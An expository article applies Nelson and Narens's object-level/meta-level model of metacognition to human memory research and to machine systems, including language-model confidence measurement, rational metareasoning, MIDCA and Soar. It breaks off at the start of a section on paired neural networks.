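# The Nelson–Narens Object-Level and Meta-Level Framework as a Template for Machine Metacognition

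## The two-level model Nelson and Narens proposed

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition, such as judging whether one knows a fact or deciding to keep studying it. In *Metamemory* (1990), the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described it as an exchange between two levels of processing. The object level does the task, such as recalling a fact. The meta level receives information about the object level, keeps a model of it and changes what it does. Nelson and Narens developed the framework from research on human memory and restated it in 1994. AI researchers have since borrowed it, some to design systems that check their own work and others to interpret what language models do when they report confidence or decline to answer.

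Suppose someone asks a woman for the capital of Australia. Before any name comes to mind, she feels that she knows it, so she starts to search her memory. She first recalls Sydney but doubts it, so she doesn't say it and tries another route, perhaps by thinking of where the parliament sits. This time she recalls Canberra, and she is sure enough to stop searching and say it.

In the framework's terms, the searching and the names that come up belong to the object level. The early sense of knowing and the doubt about Sydney are monitoring, because they pass information about the search to the meta level. Starting the search, holding back Sydney, trying a new cue and stopping are control. The meta level also has a model of the object level. This model is dynamic because it changes as the search goes on, from nothing found yet but probably known, to one weak candidate, to a strong one.

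Nelson and Narens use the same question to show that monitoring can be wrong. A person who retrieves Sydney and does not doubt it may feel that she knows the capital of Australia when she does not. Monitoring can miss part of what happens at the object level or add something that is not there, and the person may still act on the mistaken assessment.

Nelson and Narens assume that a memory search runs automatically once it has started, and that the person directs only the choice of cues. For instance, she might go through the alphabet looking for the first letter of a name, or think back to the last time she came across the name.

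### The three principles

The first principle is that cognitive processes split into two or more specifically related levels. Nelson and Narens took the names of the levels from the mathematician David Hilbert, who wrote about metamathematics, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote about metalanguage. A metalanguage is a language for talking about another language, and the meta level likewise has the object level as its subject. "Meta" is a relative label, since a process that monitors another may itself be monitored by a third. The framework allows for more than two levels, though Nelson and Narens needed only two for their work on memory. It also does not require a bottom level, so a researcher can break any component down into a more detailed diagram without first deciding what the smallest parts are.

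The second principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation. Nelson and Narens cite a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as showing that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process toward a goal. They leave the model's format open, but their diagram of a student at work suggests what it might contain. The diagram includes the student's current level of mastery of each item, the level she wants to reach, and a library of study strategies, with estimates of how fast each strategy will produce learning on each kind of item.

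The third principle names the two relations between the levels, control and monitoring, and defines them by the direction in which information flows. Nelson and Narens compare the meta level to a person using a telephone handset, with control as speaking and monitoring as listening. A person who only speaks learns nothing about what is happening at the other end. Control likewise yields no information from the object level, so the system needs a separate monitoring component. The two relations are logically independent, even where they always occur together in a real mind. Each relation carries information in only one direction, though information flows both ways across the whole system.

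Control changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself by initiating, continuing or terminating an action. The woman initiates a search when she feels that she knows the answer and terminates it when she accepts Canberra. Nelson and Narens point out that a continued action need not be the same as before, because time has passed and the total progress has changed. Their example is a player who misses an easy shot as the pressure builds after a long run of successful ones.

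Monitoring changes the state of the meta level's model. Nelson and Narens count "no change" as one possible result, although the meta level may still note the time. For example, if the woman searches for ten seconds and finds nothing, she has the same candidates as before, but she has learned something about her chances.

The relation between the levels is also asymmetric, because the meta level has a model of the object level but not the reverse. Whatever process brings up Sydney, for example, contains no representation of the doubt that follows. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which formalizes the framework for language model reasoning, calls monitoring and control "logically independent and asymmetric".

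### Three mechanisms that do not qualify

In the figure that introduces the framework, Nelson and Narens set their two-level mechanism beside three simpler ones that lack some part of it.

One kind of system has control without monitoring. It sends commands but receives no feedback on their results. The woman would work this way if she searched her memory for a fixed ten seconds and then said whatever had come up last, without checking whether it was any good.

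A meta-level can also work like a spy, with information about the system but no power over it. Nelson and Narens give the example of a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history. A person who doubted the answer "Sydney" every time but still gave it would have this kind of meta-level. This case matters for AI because a language model can produce an accurate confidence score that doesn't influence its answer, so the score alone would show monitoring at most.

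The last mechanism is symmetric. Two department chairmen can tell each other about their departments, but they have equal standing, so neither is the meta level. The same is true of two copies of an AI model that exchange answers on equal terms. Communication between two processes is therefore not enough to make one of them meta to the other.

### The judgments people make about their own memory

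Nelson and Narens use the example of a college student preparing for an exam. They divide her work into acquisition, retention and retrieval, and place monitoring judgments and control decisions along that timeline. The table gives the four main judgments, with the judgment of learning in its 1994 form.

| Judgment | When the person makes it | What it is about | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
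| Ease of learning (EOL) | Before study | How easy or hard new items will be to learn | How to study, and how much time to plan for |
| Judgment of learning (JOL) | During or after study | Future test performance on recently studied material | Whether to study an item longer |
| Feeling of knowing (FOK) | During or after study, including at the time of a test | Whether she knows an item she cannot now recall, or will recognise it later | Whether to start, continue or give up a search |
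| Retrospective confidence | After she has answered | How likely the answer is to be right | Whether to let the answer stand |

The 1994 restatement changed the definition of the JOL. In 1990, a JOL concerned only items that the person could currently recall, and an FOK concerned items that she could not. In 1994, a JOL became a prediction about any recently studied item, whether or not the person can currently recall it. For example, a student might study a word pair, immediately forget the second word, and predict how she will do on it next week. Her prediction is an FOK judgment under the 1990 definition but a JOL under the 1994 one. Anyone comparing an old experiment with a new one needs to know which definition each used.

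During study, the student uses these judgments to decide whether to keep working on an item. She first decides how well she will need to know the material on the day of the test, then raises that level to allow for what she expects to forget. Nelson and Narens call the result her norm of study. After working on an item, she judges how well she knows it and stops if the judgment reaches the norm. Otherwise, she gives the item more time, picks a strategy from her library, applies it and judges again.

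Retrieval has its own loop, which the Australian question illustrates. The person first makes a very fast preliminary FOK judgment, much as a quiz show contestant presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. People can make this judgment with fair accuracy in less time than recall takes. If the FOK is positive, the person starts searching. When a search turns up nothing, she continues only if her FOK is still high enough and she is willing to spend more time, given what she stands to gain or lose. Otherwise she gives up and makes an omission error.

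When the search turns up a candidate, she compares her confidence in it with a threshold. Her doubt about Sydney arises at this point, after retrieval but before she answers, so it comes slightly earlier than retrospective confidence in the strict sense. If Sydney falls short and nothing better appears, she may lower the threshold and say "Sydney", which would be a commission error. She may also settle for an answer she thinks has only a good chance of being right.

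EOL, JOL and FOK judgments are predictions that researchers check against a later test, whereas a retrospective confidence judgment concerns a response the person has already given. Nelson and Narens find retrospective confidence difficult to interpret, partly because reported confidence may not match internal confidence. If Sydney and Canberra both seem very plausible to the woman but the experimenter accepts only one answer, she might say "Sydney" and report low confidence because she knows Canberra may be right. If she then hears that Sydney is wrong, she may report a strong feeling of knowing, since Canberra is the only name left.

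Ease-of-learning (EOL), judgment-of-learning (JOL) and feeling-of-knowing (FOK) judgments do not correlate highly with one another, so Nelson and Narens conclude that they may monitor somewhat different aspects of memory. A machine that does well on one of these judgments may likewise do badly on another.

### What the framework assumes

The framework includes several claims about a system, some of which can hold without the others. Six of these claims are relevant to whether a machine has metacognition in this sense.

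- Separate levels. One process does the task, and another process has that process as its object. The separation is one of role, and nothing in the definition requires the two to sit in different places.
- Monitoring. Information passes from the object level to the meta level and updates what the meta level represents. A judgment about the task that draws on some other source, such as the general reputation of a question for being hard, does not meet this condition even if it turns out to be accurate.
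- Control. Information passes from the meta level to the object level and changes its state or the process itself. The change has to come from the meta level. An object-level process that slows down on hard questions for reasons of its own is not under control in this sense.
- A dynamic model. The meta level represents the object level and revises the representation as the object level changes. A fixed belief such as "I am bad at geography" may be useful and even true, but it does not follow the course of a particular search.
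- Asymmetry. The meta level models the object level, and the object level does not model the meta level.
- Simultaneous operation. The two levels are active over the same stretch of time. Nelson and Narens do not list this among their principles, but two of their three kinds of control depend on it, since nobody can continue or terminate a search that is already over. A check that begins only when an answer is complete can set off a fresh attempt, but it cannot intervene in the attempt that it judges.

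Researchers who apply the framework to AI have to decide what counts as the object level and what counts as the meta level. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), for example, the object level is a language model's attempts to solve a problem, and the meta level is a set of self-assessment signals and a learned rule that acts on them. The paper presents this as an operational translation of the framework, not as a literal model of human memory retrieval. Judging any such translation requires some knowledge of how language models work.

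### Language models in brief

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and that each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes to improve its performance. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the weights usually remain fixed once a developer has deployed the model. An ordinary deployed model therefore does not alter its weights while it answers a question, so if it keeps a dynamic model of its own processing, that model must be outside the weights.

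The network takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". For such an input the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. It then produces text by repetition. In the account of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model samples one token, adds it to the text so far, and computes a new set of probabilities for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question $q$ and the tokens before it:

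$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(x_k \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this quantity, which turns the product into a sum.

Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one input to the next, so they are the natural place to look for signs that a network represents its own uncertainty. Researchers can look for these signs with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether the answer the model is about to give is right. If the probe also succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about that property, though the network itself may not use it.

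Steering tests for use. The researcher adds a vector to the activations and observes whether behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), built such a vector for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their questions had four answer options and a fifth option to abstain. From the questions that the model had answered correctly, they selected 25 on which it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which the margin was small. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The difference is a direction $v$ that should correspond to confidence. They then scaled it to 3% of the typical size of the activations at a given layer $l$ and added it to the activations $r$ while the model worked on other questions:

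$$\tilde{r}^{(l)} = r^{(l)} + \alpha\, v^{(l)}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and ranged from 0.5 to 2. Using only correctly answered questions was sensible, because the vector might otherwise have captured the difference between right and wrong answers rather than between high and low confidence.

The same experiment shows the two usual ways to measure a language model's confidence. For log-probability confidence, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a question with four numbered options and took the probability of the number it chose from its output probabilities, without asking it to report its confidence. For verbal confidence, they ran the model again, showed it the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Verbal confidence looks more like the retrospective judgments that psychologists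 collect from people.

A confidence measure can be good or bad in two respects. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers, and discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is best. A common score for discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), measured a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71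 for the verbal confidence of Gemma 3 27B, which they considered reasonable calibration.

Researchers have not settled whether verbal or log-probability confidence is the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached different conclusions, and finds that which measure does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

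Kumaran and colleagues use terms from research on human and animal decisions to describe where verbal confidence comes from. On a first-order account, confidence is a direct reading of the evidence that produced the answer, so a language model's verbal confidence would merely repeat its token probabilities in words. On a second-order account, a further computation evaluates the answer and draws on partly independent signals. After committing to an answer, only a second-order system can recognise that the answer may be wrong, because a purely first-order system has no signal for judging it except the one that selected it. Doubting Sydney after retrieving it, as the woman does, seems to require a second-order system, because something in her memory favoured Sydney strongly enough to bring it up first and something else counted against it.

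## How monitoring and control were measured in people

Nelson and Narens could not observe information passing between the levels, so they inferred monitoring and control from what people did. They measured monitoring through reports, such as a student's rating of how likely she is to recognise an answer. They measured control through behaviour, such as how long she studies an item or whether she withholds an answer. Tests of language models use the same two kinds of measurement. For instance, Kumaran and colleagues obtained confidence scores from Gemma 3 27B and gave it the option to abstain.

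The research began with two findings that seemed paradoxical under the memory theories of the 1970s. Hart reported the earlier one in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). He asked people questions and, when they could not recall an answer, had them judge whether they would recognise it. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, these judgments predicted fairly well which answers people recognised on a later multiple-choice test. This is odd because someone who cannot retrieve an answer seems to have nothing to base the judgment on.

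The other finding was that people can say "I don't know" before they could have finished searching their memory. In both cases the judgment must rest on something other than the answer itself. Koriat (1995) later argued that a feeling of knowing (FOK) rests on whatever partial information comes to mind.

Nelson and Narens tested people's introspective reports by comparing each judgment with the person's later performance, rather than assuming the reports were true. They likened introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer took the image as a faithful view of the sky, whereas a specialist in optics, whose approach they followed, compares the image with the object to find out what the telescope distorts.

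### The retrieval loop and its two thresholds

Nelson and Narens built the fast feeling-of-knowing (FOK) judgment into the retrieval loop. If a person's first FOK falls below a threshold, she can say "I don't know" without searching. If it drops below the threshold later, she stops searching. She gives an answer she has found only if her confidence in it passes a second threshold.

If the feeling of knowing (FOK) determines when people give up, they should search longer for answers they feel they know. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found this pattern when people gave no answer, but the relation disappeared or reversed when they gave a wrong one. This fits the loop between monitoring and control, because a person who has thought of a possible answer stops searching based on her confidence in it.

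The confidence threshold can also move while memory stays the same. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers but did not change how many answers they recalled correctly or how readily they claimed they would recognise an answer. High altitude on Mount Everest made people give fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall.

### Scoring a judgment

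To measure how well judgments predict performance, Nelson and Narens used the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. The experimenter takes every pair of items in which the person got one right and the other wrong. A pair is concordant if she gave the higher rating to the item she got right, and discordant if she gave the higher rating to the other. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

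Gamma runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means that the ratings do not predict performance at all. Suppose a student fails to recall six answers, rates her feeling of knowing for each from 1 to 5, and then takes a recognition test:

| Item | FOK rating | Recognised later? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes |
| C | 3 | Yes |
| D | 3 | No |
| E | 2 | Yes |
| F | 1 | No |

Pairing each of the four recognised items with each of the two unrecognised ones gives eight pairs. Six are concordant, one is discordant because she rated D above E, and one is a tie because she gave C and D the same rating. Gamma excludes the tie, so $G = (6 - 1)/(6 + 1) \approx 0.71$.

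Gamma is closely related to the AUROC that researchers use for language models. When there are no ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus one, so a gamma of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75. But the AUROC counts a tie as half a success. In this example the AUROC is 6.5/8, or 0.81, which would convert to a gamma of 0.63. Ties are common when people or models use a coarse rating scale, and they make gamma higher than the AUROC would imply.

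Nelson and Narens preferred gamma because it requires no assumption about how confidence is distributed, and because its expected value does not change when a person becomes more or less willing to express confidence. For the same reason, it does not measure calibration. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.41 to every right answer and 0.40 to every wrong one. Her discrimination is perfect, with a gamma of 1, but her calibration is very poor, because the actual accuracy at those two ratings is 100% and 0%. She could still decide perfectly which answers to give if her threshold fell between the two ratings.

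Gamma can also differ between two people simply because one finds the task easier. Meta-d′, a later measure from signal detection theory, corrects for this. It is the level of task performance, d′, at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's does. Researchers can therefore compare it directly with the person's actual d′.

### Reliable judgments that predicted almost nothing

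In their first experiment, in 1976, Nelson and Narens showed people pairs of numbers and words once each, then asked them to compare the items two at a time and say which they were more likely to know. The judgments were very consistent. A person who ranked item A above B and B above C usually ranked A above C, and people gave much the same judgments when asked again. But the judgments barely predicted which answers people would recognise. After further experiments gave the same result, Nelson and Narens compared their subjects' view of their own memories to a fun-house mirror that shows the same false image every time.

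They suspected that people had not learned the pairs well enough to have much to monitor, and in 1980 they tested this with three groups. The first group learned each pair until they had recalled it correctly once and took the test a week later. Their mean gamma was only +.15. The second group learned the pairs to the same standard but waited four weeks, and their gamma was +.14. The third group also waited four weeks but had recalled each pair correctly four times during learning, and their gamma was +.36. The amount of learning made much more difference than the length of the delay. A published experiment from the following year found a larger effect of learning, with a median gamma of .00 after one correct recall and +.41 after four.

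Extra learning probably helps because it makes the items differ more from one another. A pan balance can be accurate and still fail to separate two nearly equal weights. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found a similar effect with general-knowledge questions. Gamma was .00 for items next to each other in a person's FOK ranking and +.77 for items at opposite ends. Even so, the share of other people who could recall an answer predicted a person's performance better than their own judgments did. A low gamma may therefore mean that the items were too similar, not that the person monitors badly. The same caution applies to a language model that scores low on a set of equally hard questions.

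Monitoring can also miss information that affects the answer. In an experiment by Jameson, Narens and colleagues, people who had failed to recall an answer saw either the correct answer or nonsense flashed very briefly on a screen before they tried again. The correct answer raised recall from 10% to 28%, but the average feeling-of-knowing (FOK) rating was almost the same in both conditions, at 5.4 and 5.2.

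### Studying until certain

In 1988, Thomas Nelson and Jacob Leonesio measured control by study time. They let people study each item for as long as they liked and found that people spent longer on items they had judged in advance to be hard. The framework predicts this link, but a correlation doesn't establish whether the judgment guides the effort or, as in some later research, the effort shapes the judgment.

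The people in this research stopped studying too soon. In one experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told them to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test, and they recalled 49%. People told to aim for accuracy spent up to ten seconds longer per item than people told to work fast, with most of the extra time spent on difficult items, but they gained very little from it. Nelson and Leonesio called this "labor in vain". Each person could study each item only once, so the result may not hold for students who return to the same material several times.

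One likely reason students stop studying early is that a word pair they have just read is still in short-term memory. It comes to mind easily, so they think they have learned it. If so, their judgments of learning (JOLs) should become more accurate once they have had time to forget the pairs that never reached long-term memory.

In *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning … Depend on When the JOLs Occur?*, Dunlosky and Nelson (1994) had 36 students study 60 pairs of unrelated nouns, such as "ocean–tree", for ten seconds each. The students learned half of the pairs by repeating them aloud and half by imagining the two things interacting. For each pair, they saw the first word alone and rated how sure they were that they would recall the second in about ten minutes. They made half of these judgments immediately after studying the pair and the rest at least 30 seconds later.

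The mean gamma was +.18 for immediate judgments and +.83 for delayed ones. When students judged pairs immediately after repeating them, they later recalled only 38% of those they had said they were 80% sure of recalling. When they judged after a delay, they recalled 96% of the repeated pairs they had rated at 100% and 3% of those they had rated at 0%.

A second experiment shows why the timing of these judgments matters for control. Students saw some pairs twice in a row and others twice with a gap between. They recalled more of the spaced pairs, and their delayed judgments were higher for those pairs, but their immediate judgments were not. A student relying on immediate judgments would have had no reason to choose spaced study.

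The effect of delay on judgments of learning (JOLs), called the delayed-JOL effect, depends on what people see when they make the judgment. As Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008) explain in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, delayed judgments are far more accurate when people see only the first word of a pair than when they see the whole pair again. Seeing only the first word prompts them to try to recall the second. Some object that successful recall is itself good practice, so making the judgment may partly make it come true. In Dunlosky and Nelson's first experiment, students recalled slightly more pairs after delayed judgments, 46% against 39%, but earlier experiments did not show this difference consistently.

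People also use the ends of the scale more often after a delay. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* reports the same shift in a replication and says it might inflate gamma. But the shift is very unlikely to be only a change in how people use the scale, because the extreme ratings in Dunlosky and Nelson's data were mostly right.

### Answering or holding back

Koriat and Goldsmith studied the last step of the retrieval loop, in which a person decides whether to give the answer she has found. In their model, she assigns her best candidate a probability of being right, $P_a$, and gives the answer if this reaches a threshold, $P_{rc}$. The threshold depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

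Researchers scored the answers in two ways. Quantity is the share of all questions that a person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of her answers that are correct. When she has to answer every question, the two are equal. When she can skip questions, she can raise her accuracy, but her quantity falls somewhat.

The cost grows as the threshold rises. Suppose a person's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she gives only answers with confidence of at least $c$, she answers a share $1 - c$ of the questions, and her average confidence in those answers is $(1 + c)/2$. Since she is calibrated, that average is also her accuracy:

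$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + c}{2}, \qquad \text{quantity} = \frac{1 - c^2}{2}$$

Raising $c$ from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 50% to 75% but lowers quantity, the share of all questions she answers correctly, from 50% to 37.5%. Raising it to 0.9 increases accuracy to 95% but lowers quantity to 9.5%. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern in a simulation.

In their first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. Some wrote their own answers, while others chose from five options. The first time, they had to answer every question and state how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could leave questions blank. They earned one shekel for each right answer and lost either one shekel or ten for each wrong answer, depending on their group.

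Students who wrote their own answers got 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions and faced a small penalty for wrong answers, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. Their confidence predicted well whether an answer was correct (gamma = .87), and predicted even better whether they would give it (gamma = .97). They relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, perhaps because they had nothing better to go on.

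A single threshold for each person accounted for 92% of these decisions. The students also adjusted their thresholds to the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer costs $L$ shekels and a right one earns one shekel, answering is worthwhile when $P_a \geq L/(1 + L)$, so the best threshold is .50 for the small penalty and .91 for the large one. The students' estimated thresholds averaged .61 and .84. Koriat and Goldsmith's method tends to overestimate the threshold, which may explain why the first average is above the best value. The second average is below the best value, which this bias cannot explain, so the students facing the large penalty probably took more risks than they should have.

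Their second experiment used misleading questions, such as one about the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. Thirty students answered these questions mixed in with ordinary ones, and the penalty was again one shekel.

| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Correct when answering everything | 28% | 12% |
| Gamma between confidence and correctness | .90 | .26 |
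| Gamma between confidence and giving the answer | .95 | .88 |
| Estimated threshold | .68 | .63 |
| Correct among answers given freely | 75% | 21% |

The students used much the same confidence threshold for both kinds of question and relied heavily on their confidence when deciding whether to answer. On the deceptive questions, however, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and withholding answers hardly helped. They needed to get at least half of their answers right to break even, but got only a fifth right.

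The deceptive questions were also harder, which might have explained the result. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore built a comparison set from ordinary and very difficult questions. When the students had to answer every question, they got 11% of this set right, about the same as for the deceptive questions. When they could skip questions, 63% of the answers they gave were right. Their recall was equally poor on both sets, so the difference between the sets came from how well the students could tell which answers to trust.

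Koriat and Goldsmith argue that the usual signal-detection analysis of memory cannot make this distinction because it treats confidence as a measure of memory strength. *No Special K!* (2007) proposes type-2 signal detection instead, which treats telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones as a separate detection task. It applies the method to decisions to withhold answers on the SAT, an American university admissions test.

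### Assumptions the experiments did not test

These experiments measured monitoring and its link to control, but mostly assumed the separate levels and the internal model. For example, a confidence value for each answer and a threshold to compare it with are enough to explain Koriat and Goldsmith's results. Their comparison set does show that monitoring can get worse while recall stays the same, which is some evidence that the two processes are distinct, but it does not show that one represents the other.

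The evidence for a dynamic model is weaker still. Such a model would have to change during a search, but most experimenters collected only one judgment per item, before or after the search. The closest thing to a test is the finding that people search longer when they have a stronger feeling of knowing, but they could do that by deciding at the start how long to search and never revising the decision.

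## Machines designed with an object level and a meta level

When Nelson and Narens restated their framework in 1994, they wrote that they knew of no learning program that contained a model of itself. They also saw no obstacle to combining metacognitive processes with connectionist models, the family that includes today's neural networks. Researchers have pursued both ideas, some by writing symbolic programs, which reason with explicit rules and records, and others by connecting pairs of small neural networks. In most of these machines, the designer decided which part does the task and which part monitors it, so we can check the framework's assumptions against the design.

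### Deciding whether to keep thinking

Much of the symbolic work was about control. A chess program cannot examine every line of play, so it has to choose which lines to explore and when to stop and move. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) call the choice of a move the object-level problem and the choice of what to compute the metalevel problem. I. J. Good proposed controlling chess search this way in 1968. From the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea under the name rational metareasoning and applied it to Othello.

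Their rule is to compute further only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Let $\mu_i$ be the program's current estimate of the value of action $i$, $\mu_i'$ its estimate after one more computation, and $c$ the cost of that computation. The value of the computation is

$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - c$$

Suppose a program must choose between two moves, with values adapted from an example by Hay and colleagues. Move A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and move B either 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. The program can find out the exact value of either move, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its total. If it acts at once, it should choose B, which is worth 1 on average. If it examines A first, it will choose A when A is worth 1.5 and B otherwise. This gives an average of (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25, or 1.05 after the deduction, so examining A first is better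 by 0.05. If the deduction were 0.3, acting at once would be better.

Examining B before acting is a waste, because the program would choose B whatever it found. Even B's lower value, 0.25, is better than A's average of 0. A computation has value only if its result could change the decision. If the program also had a third move with a known value of 1, it would switch to that move whenever B turned out to be worth 0.25, and examining B before acting would be worth (1.75 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.175.

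The rule looks only one step ahead, and Hay and colleagues point out that it tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. With only A and B available, the program could examine B, then examine A only if B turned out to be worth 0.25. That plan has an expected value of 1.0125, slightly better than acting at once, but the one-step rule gives its first step a value of −0.2.

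Looking further ahead takes computation too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* notes that choosing the right deliberation may take an extremely large amount of computation, and describes how Russell and Wefald did parts of the metareasoning in advance. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, instead proposed an algorithm that learns an approximate policy for choosing computations. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same calculation to language models.

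A program of this kind monitors the object level by using the result of each computation to update its estimates, and controls it by starting another computation or stopping. The designer supplies the model of the object level, which in the example is a list of what each computation might reveal and the resources it would use. The model is dynamic because the estimates change as results come in, but it does not describe how a computation works or why one might go wrong.

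### Ground, object and meta levels

In 2005, Michael Cox reviewed research on metacognition in computers. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, proposed a scheme for organising this research that added a ground level below Nelson and Narens's object and meta levels. The ground level is action in the world, the object level is reasoning about what to do, and the meta level is reasoning about that reasoning. When a robot crosses a room, its movements are at the ground level, its route planning is at the object level, and its decision that it has planned long enough is at the meta level.

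The extra level separates perception of the world from self-monitoring, which are easy to confuse. A robot that detects a chair in its path is perceiving the world, and it can change its route without any information about its own planning. It monitors itself only if it has information about that planning, such as how long the planner has run or whether it has produced a route.

Cox and Raja observed that researchers had studied monitoring less than control. Deciding whether to act or keep planning requires little monitoring, because the program needs only an estimate of the benefit of more planning. Their example of fuller monitoring is Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to explain unusual events in stories. It records the steps that led to each explanation. If an explanation fails, a learning component uses the record to identify the cause and sets learning goals for the program.

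### Replacing a failed planner

Cox and colleagues built both levels into the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture and described version 1.3 in *MIDCA* (2016). At the object level, the system repeatedly perceives the world, interprets what it finds, selects a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. The meta level runs a similar cycle, but its input is a trace of the object level's activity and its actions change the object level.

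In one set of tests, MIDCA stacked blocks in a simulated world where blocks sometimes caught fire. If the top of a block should have been clear but the block was burning, the object level could set itself the goal of putting out the fire. This is still reasoning about the world. The meta level has a role when the planner itself fails:

1. The planner receives a state of the world and a goal but returns no plan. The trace records the inputs and the missing output.
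2. The meta level's monitoring step takes the trace and keeps only the most recent phase.
3. Its interpretation step compares this record with an expectation that the planner will return a plan. The mismatch counts as an impasse.
4. A fixed rule turns the impasse into a goal, which is to have a planner without the flaw.
5. The meta level selects this goal and makes a plan to replace the planner.
6. A controller carries out the replacement.

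Cox and colleagues' meta level does not explain why a planner failed, which they left to future work. The rule would therefore presumably replace a sound planner that returned nothing because the goal was impossible. They showed that the mechanism runs in this scenario but reported no measurements of how much it helps.

MIDCA is built with separate levels, monitoring, control and asymmetry. Its designers supplied the meta level's model of the object level by choosing what the trace records and setting the meta level's expectations for each phase, and the trace keeps that model up to date. The two levels do not run simultaneously. Cox and colleagues suggested running their cycles concurrently in future, but in the scenario they describe, the meta level replaces a planner that has already failed and cannot interrupt one that is going wrong. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) reports later work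 on the meta level, including switching between planning algorithms while the system runs.

### Soar's impasses

Soar, a long-standing architecture for building agents, handles a similar failure without a separate meta-level module. On each cycle, stored procedural knowledge responds to the contents of working memory and selects an action. If it cannot select one, Soar adds a substate to working memory. The substate describes the reason for the impasse and gives the agent a place to reason about it (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025, *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*).

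Suppose an agent playing chess has run out of memorised opening moves, and its procedural knowledge cannot select the next one. This impasse leads to a substate, where the agent tries the available moves on internal copies of the position and compares the results. Choosing a move resolves the impasse and ends the metareasoning. The agent uses the same memories and much of the same knowledge throughout, and only the subject of its reasoning changes.

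Laird and colleagues propose giving agents more information of this kind by having each module report its current state to working memory. The reports would include signs that an answer is available but not yet retrieved, which they call a feeling of knowing. In their illustration, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe". It learns from the reports that the word is uncommon yet very familiar, infers that it was probably the answer to an earlier game, and discards it. Under this proposal, the agent cannot inspect its long-term memory directly and reasons only about what reaches working memory.

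Laird and colleagues call designs like MIDCA, which put special modules on top of ordinary cognition, the "Nelson and Narens model", and contrast them with their own unified design, Soar. But Nelson and Narens separated the levels by role, not by location, so Soar can also fit the framework. Its description of an impasse serves as monitoring, and the choice that ends the impasse serves as control. The designers supplied the format of the substate, and stored and learned knowledge fills it in. The asymmetry between levels is less secure than in MIDCA because ordinary reasoning and metareasoning share one working memory, and no structural boundary keeps ordinary reasoning from using information about the metareasoning. The two also take turns, since metareasoning starts only when ordinary reasoning gets stuck.

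### Networks that bet on another network's answers

A connectionist network trained to recognise digits can use its knowledge only for that task, and cannot report how good that knowledge is. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, addressed this limit by connecting a network that does a task to a second network that observes the first.

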